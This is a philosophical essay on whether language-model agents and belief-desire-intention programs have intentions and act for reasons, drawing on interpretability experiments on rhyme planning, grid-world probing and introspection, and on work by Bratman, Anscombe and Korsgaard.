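Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realist accounts of agency leave something out. An interpretationist attributes goals only where behaviour is coherent, so anything with attributed goals must have some coherence. A realist has no such guarantee, because each internal state can get its content separately. Suppose one state in the travel software represents the professor being on the 18:00 flight and leads the software to buy a ticket. Another represents him hosting the donors in Madrid at 19:00 and leads it to confirm the restaurant. Both states really do represent goals, but examining either one alone would not reveal that they conflict.

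According to *Representation and Agency*, Shea's summary of the argument, a system runs a greater risk of working against itself as it gets better at pursuing goals. A thermostat has little opportunity to do so because it maintains only one setting. A program that pursues twenty goals, and plans several steps towards each, can easily take one step that defeats the purpose of another. People, for example, plan further ahead than any other animal, and a good deal of incoherence is normal among them.

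Shea illustrates this with a buffet. A person wants both food and social status, and friends will think less of someone who gorges. It may be reasonable to give either goal more weight. But if the person gives up status for food at one moment and food for status shortly afterwards, they end up with little of either. Even if each choice is the best available means to its goal, the person lacks a fairly stable way of trading the two goals off against each other, and calculating the means better would not provide one.

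Shea concludes that an account of agency should include mechanisms that keep a system's goals consistent and give it some unity of purpose. A system is more of an agent the more sophisticated these mechanisms are, and the better it can represent goals and work out how to reach them. Engineers who want to build agents would therefore have to provide these mechanisms through design or training.

I find no good reply on behalf of a realist who simply ignores the problem.

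But Shea uses "coherence" in a deliberately loose sense, and stable trade-offs between goals are a weaker requirement than plan consistency. Marta might always rank the conference above the donors and still, through inattention, intend both the flight and the dinner for Thursday evening. A system might also behave coherently without any mechanism that keeps it coherent, for example because its user only ever asks for one trip at a time. On Shea's account, that coherence would count for little, which seems right, since the system's plans could clash as soon as somebody asked for two trips.

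### A plan or a prediction?

A realist also has to say which internal states are intentions. This is especially difficult for language models, because engineers train them to predict text. A state that represents a particular word might be a plan to write the word or a prediction that it is coming, like the one Anscombe's runner bases on her habits.

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?* the five features he uses to judge how closely a state resembles an intention. The most basic is a directive function. If the fridge turns out to be empty, someone who believes there is beer in it should drop the belief, while someone who intends there to be beer in it should go and buy some. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas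 an intention is supposed to make the world fit it.

Intentions can also concern the distant future, such as retiring at 65, and they can be abstract, such as getting a well-paid job of some kind. Williams takes the remaining two features, commitment and planning, largely from Bratman. Commitment covers settling on one option among several and sticking to it, so it includes both consistency among intentions and stability. In planning, an intention leads an agent to look for ways to carry it out and to rule out incompatible options.

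Williams first applies these criteria to function vectors. If a model reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", it will probably continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern of activations that plays a large part in this. When they inserted it while a model was processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare". The pattern is abstract, since it works for many words, and it seems to direct the model to do something. But its effect is more like switching on a skill than deciding what to do, and the researchers did not study how one such pattern constrains another.

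### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Williams's other case is closer to a plan. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that researchers can link to something recognisable, such as a word. The finding suggests that the model was not improvising the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

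The researchers then changed the features to see what effect they had. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the end. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

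This was evidence from a few examples and one model whose weights are not public. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, devised a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines of each kind, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was completing a new couplet:

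change = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

They changed the activations at only one position, the end of the first line. The models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without interference. If the activations there had nothing to do with the coming rhyme, changing them should not have altered it predictably. The rest of the second line changed too. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

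Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the final word and the whole first line, and had the models generate a new final word. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the words in the middle of the line must have made that rhyme more likely.

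### What the rhyme experiment leaves open

The interventions show that the early state helps to cause the final word. This is not enough to make it an intention, because a language model's forecasts also cause its words. The program picks each word from the probabilities that the model assigns. A model that was very good at predicting human poets might represent the word a poet planned to end the line with and adjust its predictions for the middle of the line to match. Williams raises a related difficulty. A "rabbit" feature that is active while a model reads a prompt may only describe the text, because the model is not writing anything yet. The same feature could direct the model's output once it starts to write.

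Some philosophers would say that the feature's function depends on its history. Pumping blood is the heart's function, and not just one of its effects, because it helped earlier animals survive. By this standard, the "rabbit" feature has a directive function only if training selected it for directing what the model writes. In ordinary next-word training, the model predicts text that already exists, so the feature's influence on writing might be a by-product. Williams notes that other kinds of training have the model generate text, so some models might meet this standard while others do not.

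*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it for, and that each part's function is whatever it contributes to that. This would avoid the question of history. The Romans, for example, wanted concrete that would survive in seawater. On this account, the minerals that made it durable had the function of forming structures that resist fracture, even though the Romans knew nothing about them. Similarly, the "rabbit" feature would have the function of steering towards a rhyme whenever somebody uses the model to write verse. This fits how engineers talk about the parts of a model. It is less attractive as an account of intention, because what Marta intends does not depend on what anybody uses her for.

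Z. B. Ward (2026) sets a stricter standard in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. A directive state must make a specific contribution to an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour, so that it helps to explain how the system reaches the outcome when conditions vary. The rhyme features meet this standard fairly well, since the same inserted word ended quite different lines in different poems. A harder test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of a line and see whether the model still ended the line with "rabbit".

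Even if the feature has a directive function, it only partly meets the requirements for a plan. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together and both influenced the line, which Williams regards as the models' clearest departure from human intentions. Williams suspects that the problem is general, because these networks always have many features active at once and the program chooses among the likely words partly by chance. If so, one ending may be more likely than the others, but none is fixed until the word appears.

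The experiment also provides little evidence about stability. The plan has to last about six words, and nothing happens in that time to give the model a reason to reconsider. An agent that keeps to Thursday's flight must maintain its choice through new messages, cheaper offers and other tasks.

The evidence of means-end reasoning is somewhat better. Williams points out that a feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for suitable words, much as an end leads a person to think of means. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" for the rhyme instead. But "habit" was already active, so the model may have fallen back on the next strongest candidate. The result of inserting "green" also fits the means-end interpretation poorly. If the model had been choosing words as means to a rhyme, it should have rejected a word that did not rhyme, but it often wrote towards "green"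 anyway. One could reply that the researchers forced the choice on the model, as a hypnotist might force one on a person, but then the experiment is a weak test of means-end coherence.

### Maps and moves in a grid world

A study of a model moving around a grid is more informative, because the model has to take many steps towards a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid with walls and a goal square. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

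In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key before it could reach the goal. It succeeded every time, which is good behavioural evidence that it can act on means-end relations. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Shea's mechanisms would have to manage this sort of conflict.

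The team also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, and the best ones identified around 70% of the squares correctly. The resulting maps were imprecise, especially about walls, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers could then check whether moves that were wrong on the real grid made sense given the model's own map. On average, about 58% of them were right on the reconstructed grid. This is relevant to the requirement of consistency with beliefs, which applies even when the beliefs are mistaken.

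The explanation is only partly successful. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed map, so the map explained the moves slightly less well than the grid did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having picked only the single most likely square for the model and for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several likely squares, but this also gives any move more chances to count as right.

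They also found traces of plans when they used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves from a single set of activations. The probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time just before the model began to reason in text and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. It was much less accurate on longer sequences, predicting the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases before the reasoning and in fewer afterward, though guessing would succeed in about 0.1%. The model therefore seems to represent a rough route, which becomes harder to detect as it prepares to act. It may recompute much of the route at every step, in which case it has no stored intention to keep stable.

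The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. For a realist, the most important result is that changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, editing the internal board state did change the moves. The probes here found states with plausible content, but nobody has yet shown that those states guide what the model does.

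### Representations without settled dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion about language models in general. They hold that models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions also require. Their evidence for the representations includes studies like the one of Othello-GPT, the rhyme experiment, and work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that models trained only on text represent where places are and when events happened.

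Goldstein and Levinstein draw their evidence about action from games and software. Mei and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. After playing the proposer, GPT-4 asked for a smaller share when it took the other role. Coding agents are a stronger case because they divide a task into parts, often write out a plan, follow it, and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein count this as suggestive, but note that users set the goals and that the agents usually start each session with no memory of the last. An agent's behaviour may also be a mix of tendencies from different stages of training and different instructions, with no single order of goals.

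They consider instability potentially the most serious threat, since a small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently. This is a problem for realists as well as interpretationists, because if an internal state guides behaviour under one wording but not another, it is doubtful that the state has the causal role of a belief or an intention.

One reply is that a model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it in different ways in different conversations. This is possible, but almost any helpful answer could count as an attempt to please, so the reply needs evidence from the model's internals. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that each session might produce a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. The agent in a chess session would then not need to share the aims of the agent in a poetry session. This would allow for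 short-lived intentions but not long-lived ones, because no agent that existed on Monday would still be there on Thursday to put the professor on his flight. A program could save Monday's decision in a file and give it to the next session, but whether the plan stayed stable would then depend on the program as well as the model.

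## The view that the requirements can be written into a program

A decision saved to a file on Monday can guide an agent on Thursday only if the agent's program uses the file to choose what to do next. Artificial intelligence researchers worked on how to design such programs decades before anyone built an agent on a language model, and they treated Bratman's theory as a specification. If an intention is whatever settles a choice, prompts a search for means and rules out conflicting options, then an engineer can write a component that does those things. The resulting programs are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents because they keep separate records of the state of the world, the outcomes worth achieving and what the agent has settled on doing.

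### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, wrote one of the first such specifications in formal logic. Beliefs and goals are basic in their theory, and intentions are a special kind of goal. The main building block is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p, motivated by q, if

- it believes that p is false now,
- it has the goal that p be true later, and
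- it will keep this goal at least until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q is false.

Suppose the travel software has the goal that the professor be on the 18:00 flight, and q is that he is due to speak in Vienna on Friday. The software may drop the goal once he is on board, or once it learns that the airline has cancelled the flight or the organisers have cancelled his talk. It may not drop the goal just because a rival airline offers a slightly cheaper ticket. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff 1991) describes the version of the theory without q, in which a "fanatically" committed agent drops a goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. Such an agent would keep trying to get the professor on the flight even after learning that the organisers had cancelled his talk.

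On this theory, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. This belief requirement excludes accidents. Davidson's climber may have wanted to be rid of the man on his rope, but when his nerve failed and he let go, he was not carrying out an intention, because he had not believed he was about to let go. Similarly, to intend a result, such as the professor's arrival in Vienna, an agent must have a persistent goal of doing something that brings the result about, and some idea beforehand of what it will do.

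The definition also separates intended results from side effects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may expect it to hurt. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, the patient stops expecting pain and does not look for some other way to be hurt, so the pain was never a persistent goal. Ward and colleagues likewise classed the squeak of the robot's hinge as a side effect, but they used a different test. They asked what the robot would do if the squeak were certain, whereas Cohen and Levesque ask what happens when the agent learns that a side effect is avoidable.

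The definition does not settle how broad q should be. If q is only that the talk is going ahead, the software will keep to the 18:00 flight even when a far better connection appears. If q is that no better flight exists, any better offer releases the software from its commitment, so it has to keep comparing flights to check whether it is still committed. Munindar Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, suggested that commitment inherently involves some irrationality. That seems right at least in the sense that an agent that changed course whenever further thought favoured a change would have no commitments.

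### A loop that enforces the requirements

A definition like this constrains how an agent's goals change over time, but it doesn't specify what a program should do next. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, supplied a procedure. Their main example is air traffic control, where a system has to estimate arrival times, put the aircraft in order and send instructions while the wind keeps changing. If the system worked out the best order again after every change, as decision theory would require, it could run out of time to act. A conventional program would carry its first answer through to the end, even if that order no longer worked. Rao and Georgeff therefore have the system store its current choice as a separate component, the intention, and reconsider it only after a significant change.

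The program then repeats a short loop. For the professor's trip, it would run like this:

| Step | What the travel program does | Requirement it helps to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Generate options | Reads the queue of new events, finds the request for Vienna and lists possible flights | Means-end coherence |
| Deliberate | Selects the 18:00 flight | None directly |
| Update intentions | Adds the flight, subject to a check that it is compatible with what is already there | Both kinds of consistency |
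| Execute | Sends the booking request, if that step is now due | Means-end coherence |
| Collect new events | Adds the airline's reply to the queue | Consistency with beliefs |
| Drop successes | Removes the booking task once the airline confirms | Stability, since the task lasts until then |
| Drop impossibilities | Removes the flight if the airline has cancelled it | Consistency with beliefs |

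Stability comes mostly from what the loop lacks. No step removes the 18:00 flight merely because a new calculation would favour another one.

Designers can make an agent more or less committed to its intentions. A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its intentions. Marta would make this mistake if she decided to believe in a faster road to the airport. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops intentions that they make impossible. An open-minded agent also drops intentions when its desires change. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice to the designer and do not call any of the three correct.

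They used the single-minded version in OASIS, an air traffic system that was being tested on live radar data at Sydney airport when they wrote. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind, up to seventy or eighty in all. The agent in charge of the landing order kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. It did not reconsider the order when the wind changed if every aircraft could still meet its slot.

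The full loop is an idealisation, because its compatibility checks would require working out everything that follows from the agent's beliefs and intentions, and Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that no program can compute this. Their working systems store only simple facts about the present and take their plans from a library that people have written. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold before it can start, and a list of actions or further goals. When the program reaches a further goal, it looks for a plan to achieve it and places that plan on top of the first. An intention is a stack of such plans, so the end stays in the stack until the means are complete.

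This is a fairly direct way to enforce means-end coherence. Consistency among intentions is less secure, because several stacks can run side by side and Rao and Georgeff describe no general test of whether they can all succeed. The flight to Vienna and the dinner in Madrid could occupy separate stacks unless a programmer had remembered to make a free evening a condition of one of the plans. Consistency then depends on the programmers' care as well as on the program's rules.

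### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often such an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simulated grid in which holes appeared and later vanished, and an agent scored points by filling holes before they vanished. Bold agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. They also varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

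The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent their time confirming plans that were still good. If a hole is ten steps away and planning takes as long as one step, a bold agent gets there in eleven units of time and a cautious one needs twenty. When the world changed quickly, the bold agents lost more of their score, since they kept walking towards holes that had gone. Cautious agents could then outscore them if planning was fast. When planning was slow, bold agents still did better, even in a fast-changing world. A bold agent that also reconsidered when its target vanished did better than one that did not, and Rao and Georgeff's rule of reopening intentions after significant changes follows the same idea.

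These results support Bratman's claim that habits of reconsideration should be judged by how well they serve an agent over the long run, and they suggest that no single habit is best everywhere. But nobody else relied on the plans of the agents in the grid, so the experiment tests his argument from limited time but not his argument from coordination.

### What cheap planning does to commitment

Language models have changed the calculation, because they can write a new plan in seconds. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out what an ideal agent would do when something breaks its plan. It can repair the plan, make a new one, or abandon the goal for some fallback, such as passing the problem to a person. The values of the three options are

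repair = V − loss of quality − cost of repairing − σ × changes made by the repair

replan = V − cost of replanning − σ × changes made by the new plan

abandon = W

Here V is the value of the best plan still available, and W is the value of the fallback. σ is Tewari's "stability price", the loss each change causes for people and programs relying on the old plan.

Suppose the airline cancels the 18:00 flight and V is 100. Repairing the plan by adding a late connection involves 2 changes. It subtracts 2 from V, and another 10 because the trip is worse. Planning the trip from scratch subtracts 1 but involves 8 changes, including a new hotel and a new time for the hosts. With no penalty for changes, the new plan is worth 99 and the repair 88. With a penalty σ of 3 per change, the new plan is worth 75 and the repair 82, so the agent should choose the repair, even though it makes the trip worse.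 The two options are worth the same when σ = 11/6, or about 1.8.

Tewari proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that the best policy is to repair damage up to a threshold depth and, beyond it, to replan or abandon the goal. Depth includes the later steps that relied on the broken one. In a plan of ten steps that each depend on the one before, breaking a step at random puts 5.5 steps in doubt on average, counting the broken one. With two separate chains of five, the average is 3, and with ten independent steps it is 1. This gives engineers a reason to avoid long chains of dependent bookings where they can.

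If replanning uses no resources and σ is zero, it is best to replan after every disturbance, as long as the goal is still worth pursuing. Bratman's argument from limited time is therefore weaker when planning takes little time or computation, and the argument from coordination becomes the main one. Coordination may matter even to an agent that works alone, because its session on Thursday relies on the file from Monday much as a colleague would.

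Tewari also considers an agent that faces one disruption after another. If every revision carries some penalty, the agent should keep following a plan that it would never choose if it were starting over, and revise only when the mismatch between the plan and the world becomes large enough. This is then the best available policy, even though it looks irrational to someone who assumes that revising carries no penalty.

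These results are mathematical and concern an idealised agent. Tewari ran no experiments with working agents, and someone still has to choose σ. Some empirical evidence supports the assumption that repairing a plan disturbs it less than replanning does. In one set of planning experiments by Fox and colleagues, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66%.

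### What to keep when the user changes the task

Sometimes the user's wishes change while the world stays the same. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, approaches this through belief revision, a branch of logic that studies how beliefs should change when new information arrives. An agent might have searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", the agent can keep all three results. If the user no longer wants anything fancy, the agent can drop the rating filter and adjust the next step. If the user would now prefer to be near the airport, the location filter is out of date, and so is the rating filter, because it was applied to hotels in the wrong part of town.

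Chowdhury requires the revised plan to satisfy the new request, reuse only results that are still valid, leave unaffected steps unchanged, contain no contradictions and cost as little as possible. Leaving unaffected steps unchanged is a form of stability, and avoiding contradictions is a form of consistency.

The airport case shows why judging one step at a time fails. The user's wishes about ratings have not changed, so someone who looks only at the rating filter cannot tell that an earlier result has become useless. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule with such limited information can always avoid both stale results and wasted work. The proposed remedy is to ask a language model once what the user has changed, then have an ordinary program trace the consequences through the plan.

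On 188 artificial plans, GPT-4o recovered 28% of the possible savings when it judged each step separately, and it reused 30 stale results. When GPT-4o only had to classify the change, the system recovered all the savings and reused nothing stale. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also went from poor results to perfect ones. On a travel benchmark with paraphrased requests, the method recovered 90% of the savings, against 44% for step-by-step judgements. But on a different set of tasks, GPT-4o recovered 98.5% step by step, although it reused one stale result. These models are now old, and the changes came from templates, paraphrases and a model's rewriting, not from real users. A stronger model that can read the whole plan may need less help. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a judge that cannot see what happened to the earlier steps.

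### Plans stored as sentences

Rao and Georgeff's systems stored beliefs as simple formulas, but a language model agent can keep both beliefs and plans in English. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to play the residents of Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. A program adds the agent's observations to a running file called the memory stream, and the language model, GPT-3.5, scores them for importance. The model then draws broader conclusions from the memories that seem relevant and writes a plan for the day. The plan goes into the same file and shapes what the agent does, though the model can revise it as things happen.

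One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design resembles folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They propose that an agent believes that P if its memory stream contains a sentence stating that P, and desires P if the stream contains a sentence such as "You desire that P". The surrounding program gives these sentences their roles by determining how the model uses them to choose an action. The party planner also fits a standard definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which an agent desires something if it tends to act in ways that would achieve it if the agent's beliefs were true. An interpretationist would also say that the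 agent desires a party, since little besides that goal connects its conversations that day.

The party is good evidence that a written goal can organise a day's behaviour. But a sentence in the stream affects behaviour only if the program retrieves it and the model acts on it, and researchers have since measured how often agents depart from their own written plans. The design, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, also lacks an equivalent of Rao and Georgeff's compatibility check. The same file could contain a plan to be at the café at five and another to be at the library at five, and only the language model's judgement would prevent the clash.

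How the record is written can greatly affect whether the model succeeds. In 120 runs with GPT-5, Chowdhury kept the work already done and gave the model the full history of its messages after the task changed. The model succeeded 11% of the time, no better than when it started again. With the same work and a short statement of what was done and what remained, it succeeded 52% of the time. The short statement is closer to what Bratman means by a plan, because it presents some questions as settled and others as open.

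### Building in reasons as well as plans

A plan can list what an agent will do without recording why. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard vocabulary for recording the reasons of BDI agents. It can link a desire to the beliefs that motivated it, and any belief, desire or intention to its justification. A user could ask about the travel program's desire for a Thursday flight and get back the belief that the conference opens at nine on Friday.

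Such a link might be only a label that somebody attached to the decision. Chowdhury's system uses a similar record to decide what to discard. For each step, the program notes which of the user's requirements it consulted. If the user moves the conference to Friday afternoon, the program can find and reopen every booking that relied on the morning opening. This is a small, engineered form of reasons-responsiveness, and it works only for considerations the program recorded. If the language model also chose the flight because of something missing from the notes, the program will not reopen the choice when that changes.

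Other researchers try to build in normative reasons. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, start with an agent that learns from rewards and add a component that allows only actions in line with the moral reasons it recognises. A judge's feedback on particular cases improves the component over time.

This could make an agent behave better, but acting in line with a reason is different from acting for it. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels, and it stops to help a drowning person because its moral component has blocked every other action. The person's danger is a normative reason to stop, and it explains why the robot stopped. Whether it was the robot's motivating reason depends on whether we count the moral component as part of the agent or as a constraint on it. One argument for counting it as part of the agent is that a person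 who acts from conscience despite her greed still acts for her own reasons.

### Does calling it an intention make it one?

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named part of a program UNDERSTAND and then assumed that it understood something. He suggested renaming the part G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. A related doubt applies to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose "beliefs" are data structures that represent parts of the world and whose "intentions" represent a chosen course of action. In *Communication Breakdown*, Kibble argues that it is unclear whether such programs have the concepts that Davidson thought any belief requires. Davidson held that nobody can believe just one thing. To believe that a flight leaves at 18:00, one needs many other beliefs about flights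 and times, and the ability to draw conclusions from them.

Functionalists hold that a state is an intention because of what it does, so they can accept McDermott's test. If we rename the travel program's list of intentions G0034, an entry on it will still start a search for means, block a conflicting booking and last until the professor flies or the airline cancels. If doing those jobs makes something an intention, the entry is still one under the new name. Rao and Georgeff go further, saying that a system can meet their specification without separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. They use separate ones because this makes a system easier to build, check and communicate with.

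The reply succeeds only to the extent that the entry does those jobs. A file called "intentions" that no part of the program reads is not an intention on any functionalist view, and a stored plan that fails to exclude conflicting plans does only some of them. The reply also works better against McDermott than against Kibble, because some of the jobs may require concepts. An agent needs to know something about cities and travel to see that the flight rules out a dinner in Madrid. A classic BDI program contains only the knowledge its programmers wrote down, though it reliably acts on what it has stored. A language model can draw the conclusion about Madrid without a special rule, but it may fail to act on it. Chowdhury's division of labour, in which a model interprets the request and a program enforces the consequences, sensibly combines their strengths.

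Kibble also discusses Davidson's point that a military drone attacks a target because the people who designed and operate it have desires, not because the drone has any. A functionalist can answer that a goal can belong to an agent even if it came from someone else. Marta books the trip because her employer wants the professor in Vienna, but she still intends to book it. However, Marta can also ask whether the trip is worth making, whereas a BDI agent's loop starts from whatever desires its designers and users have supplied.

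## The view that acting for a reason takes commitment or self-knowledge that machines lack

A program built on Rao and Georgeff's loop could keep the professor's bookings consistent for years without knowing what it was doing. Some philosophers think that such a program would never act for a reason, because an agent must know its own actions in a special way or commit itself to the reasons it acts on. Other critics doubt that language models can mean what they write, or that they are stable enough to be bound by a decision. These arguments rest on different premises, so answering one may not answer the others.

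### Knowing what one is doing without looking

Anscombe pointed out that people can say what they are doing without looking. A teacher who shuts her eyes while writing on the blackboard still knows that she is writing up the homework, and that she is doing it so the class can copy it. She needs to look only to check that the chalk is leaving a mark. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and did not consider it a kind of inner observation.

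Anscombe explained the idea with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in his basket. If the shopper picks up margarine when his list includes butter, he has to put the margarine back, but if the detective has written "butter", the detective has to correct his own list. The two lists differ in direction of fit, as intentions and beliefs do, and practical knowledge is like the shopper's list. Anscombe described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", meaning that an agent's understanding of an action helps make it the action it is.

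The travel software might write "I am booking the 18:00 flight." It is in the detective's position if it got this from the log of its own tool calls, and closer to the shopper's if the state that produced the sentence is also directing the booking. Its response to a mismatch would be some evidence of which position it is in. If the log shows a seat on the 20:00 flight, software that only reports what is in its log would say that it was booking the 20:00, whereas software with something like practical knowledge would cancel the seat and try again. This evidence is not conclusive, because a program that relied entirely on its log could also check its bookings against its instructions.

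The controversial premise is that acting for a reason requires practical knowledge. Animals pursue goals, but on this view they do not act for reasons in the full sense, and the same might be true of machines. Davidson gave a well-known counterexample to the idea that people always know what they are intentionally doing. A man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once, not confident that the tenth will be legible. If it is, he has made ten legible copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. A follower of Anscombe can reply that the man at least knew he was trying to make them.

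*How We Know What We're Doing* accepts that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it, but denies that an intention is a belief, or even that it must include the belief that one will do what one intends. If this is right, an agent could have intentions without knowing what they are, and poor self-knowledge would not show that a machine had no intentions.

### Injected thoughts and borrowed words

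Even on Anscombe's view, practical knowledge need not be a conscious belief, so a machine's lack of conscious experience would not settle whether it had practical knowledge. Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, published in 2025 as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the more basic ability of models to report their own internal states accurately.

For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern associated with the word. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added one of these patterns to the activations while the model answered. He counted the answer as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept in coherent text, and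 reported the injection before mentioning the concept. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words, as the detective infers the shopper's plans from the basket.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect a thought. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed." The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agreeable. But the result depended on explaining the experiment first. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection.

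Later work found similar effects in models with public weights, but also reasons for caution. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving one model a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while such information helped another model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that results depended heavily on the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after its controls. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect unusual activity in themselves but often make up what it is, so they may not know what they are thinking.

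Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Anscombe's subject, because it concerns whether a model meant to do something. Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but then filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, adding the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence.

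Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 disowned the supplied word significantly less often when Lindsey added the matching pattern. A pattern for a different word did not reduce the denials as much, and the matching pattern had no similar effect when Lindsey added it only after the supplied answer. When the model accepted a word as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of it.

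Its answer to "Did you mean to?" therefore depends partly on an earlier internal state, not just on rereading the conversation. This is some evidence that a model can do more than infer its intentions from the text. But the teacher knows what she is doing while she does it, and that knowledge guides what she does. The model was judging a word already on the page, and the state it relied on may have been only a prediction of what would come next.

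A perfect score on the injection test would not amount to practical knowledge either, because a model that could read all its own activations would still be learning about itself by observation. The experiments also don't show whether the reasons a model gives for its actions produce those actions. The models tested are now more than a year old, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

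### Making a reason one's own

In *Acting for a reason*, Korsgaard (2008) holds that to be moved by a reason, an agent must respond to a fact and be aware that responding in this way is appropriate. When Marta sees the rival ticket on Wednesday, she is tempted to save twenty euros. She asks whether the saving justifies changing a flight that the hosts in Vienna have planned around, decides that it does not, and keeps the booking for that reason.

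In doing so, Marta commits herself to a principle, roughly that a small saving does not justify upsetting other people's arrangements. The principle also applies to next month's trip. Korsgaard argues that if Marta acted on no principle at all, nothing would distinguish her from the impulses passing through her, and each act would belong to the strongest impulse. By acting on principles, she makes herself into a unified agent who can be the author of her actions, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. Berdini's thesis on Korsgaard describes this as an account of how an agent's psychology must be organised for an action to be genuinely the agent's own.

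Korsgaard also argues that people cannot opt out of being agents, since choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action. This may be right about people, but it does not show whether a language model faces choices at all.

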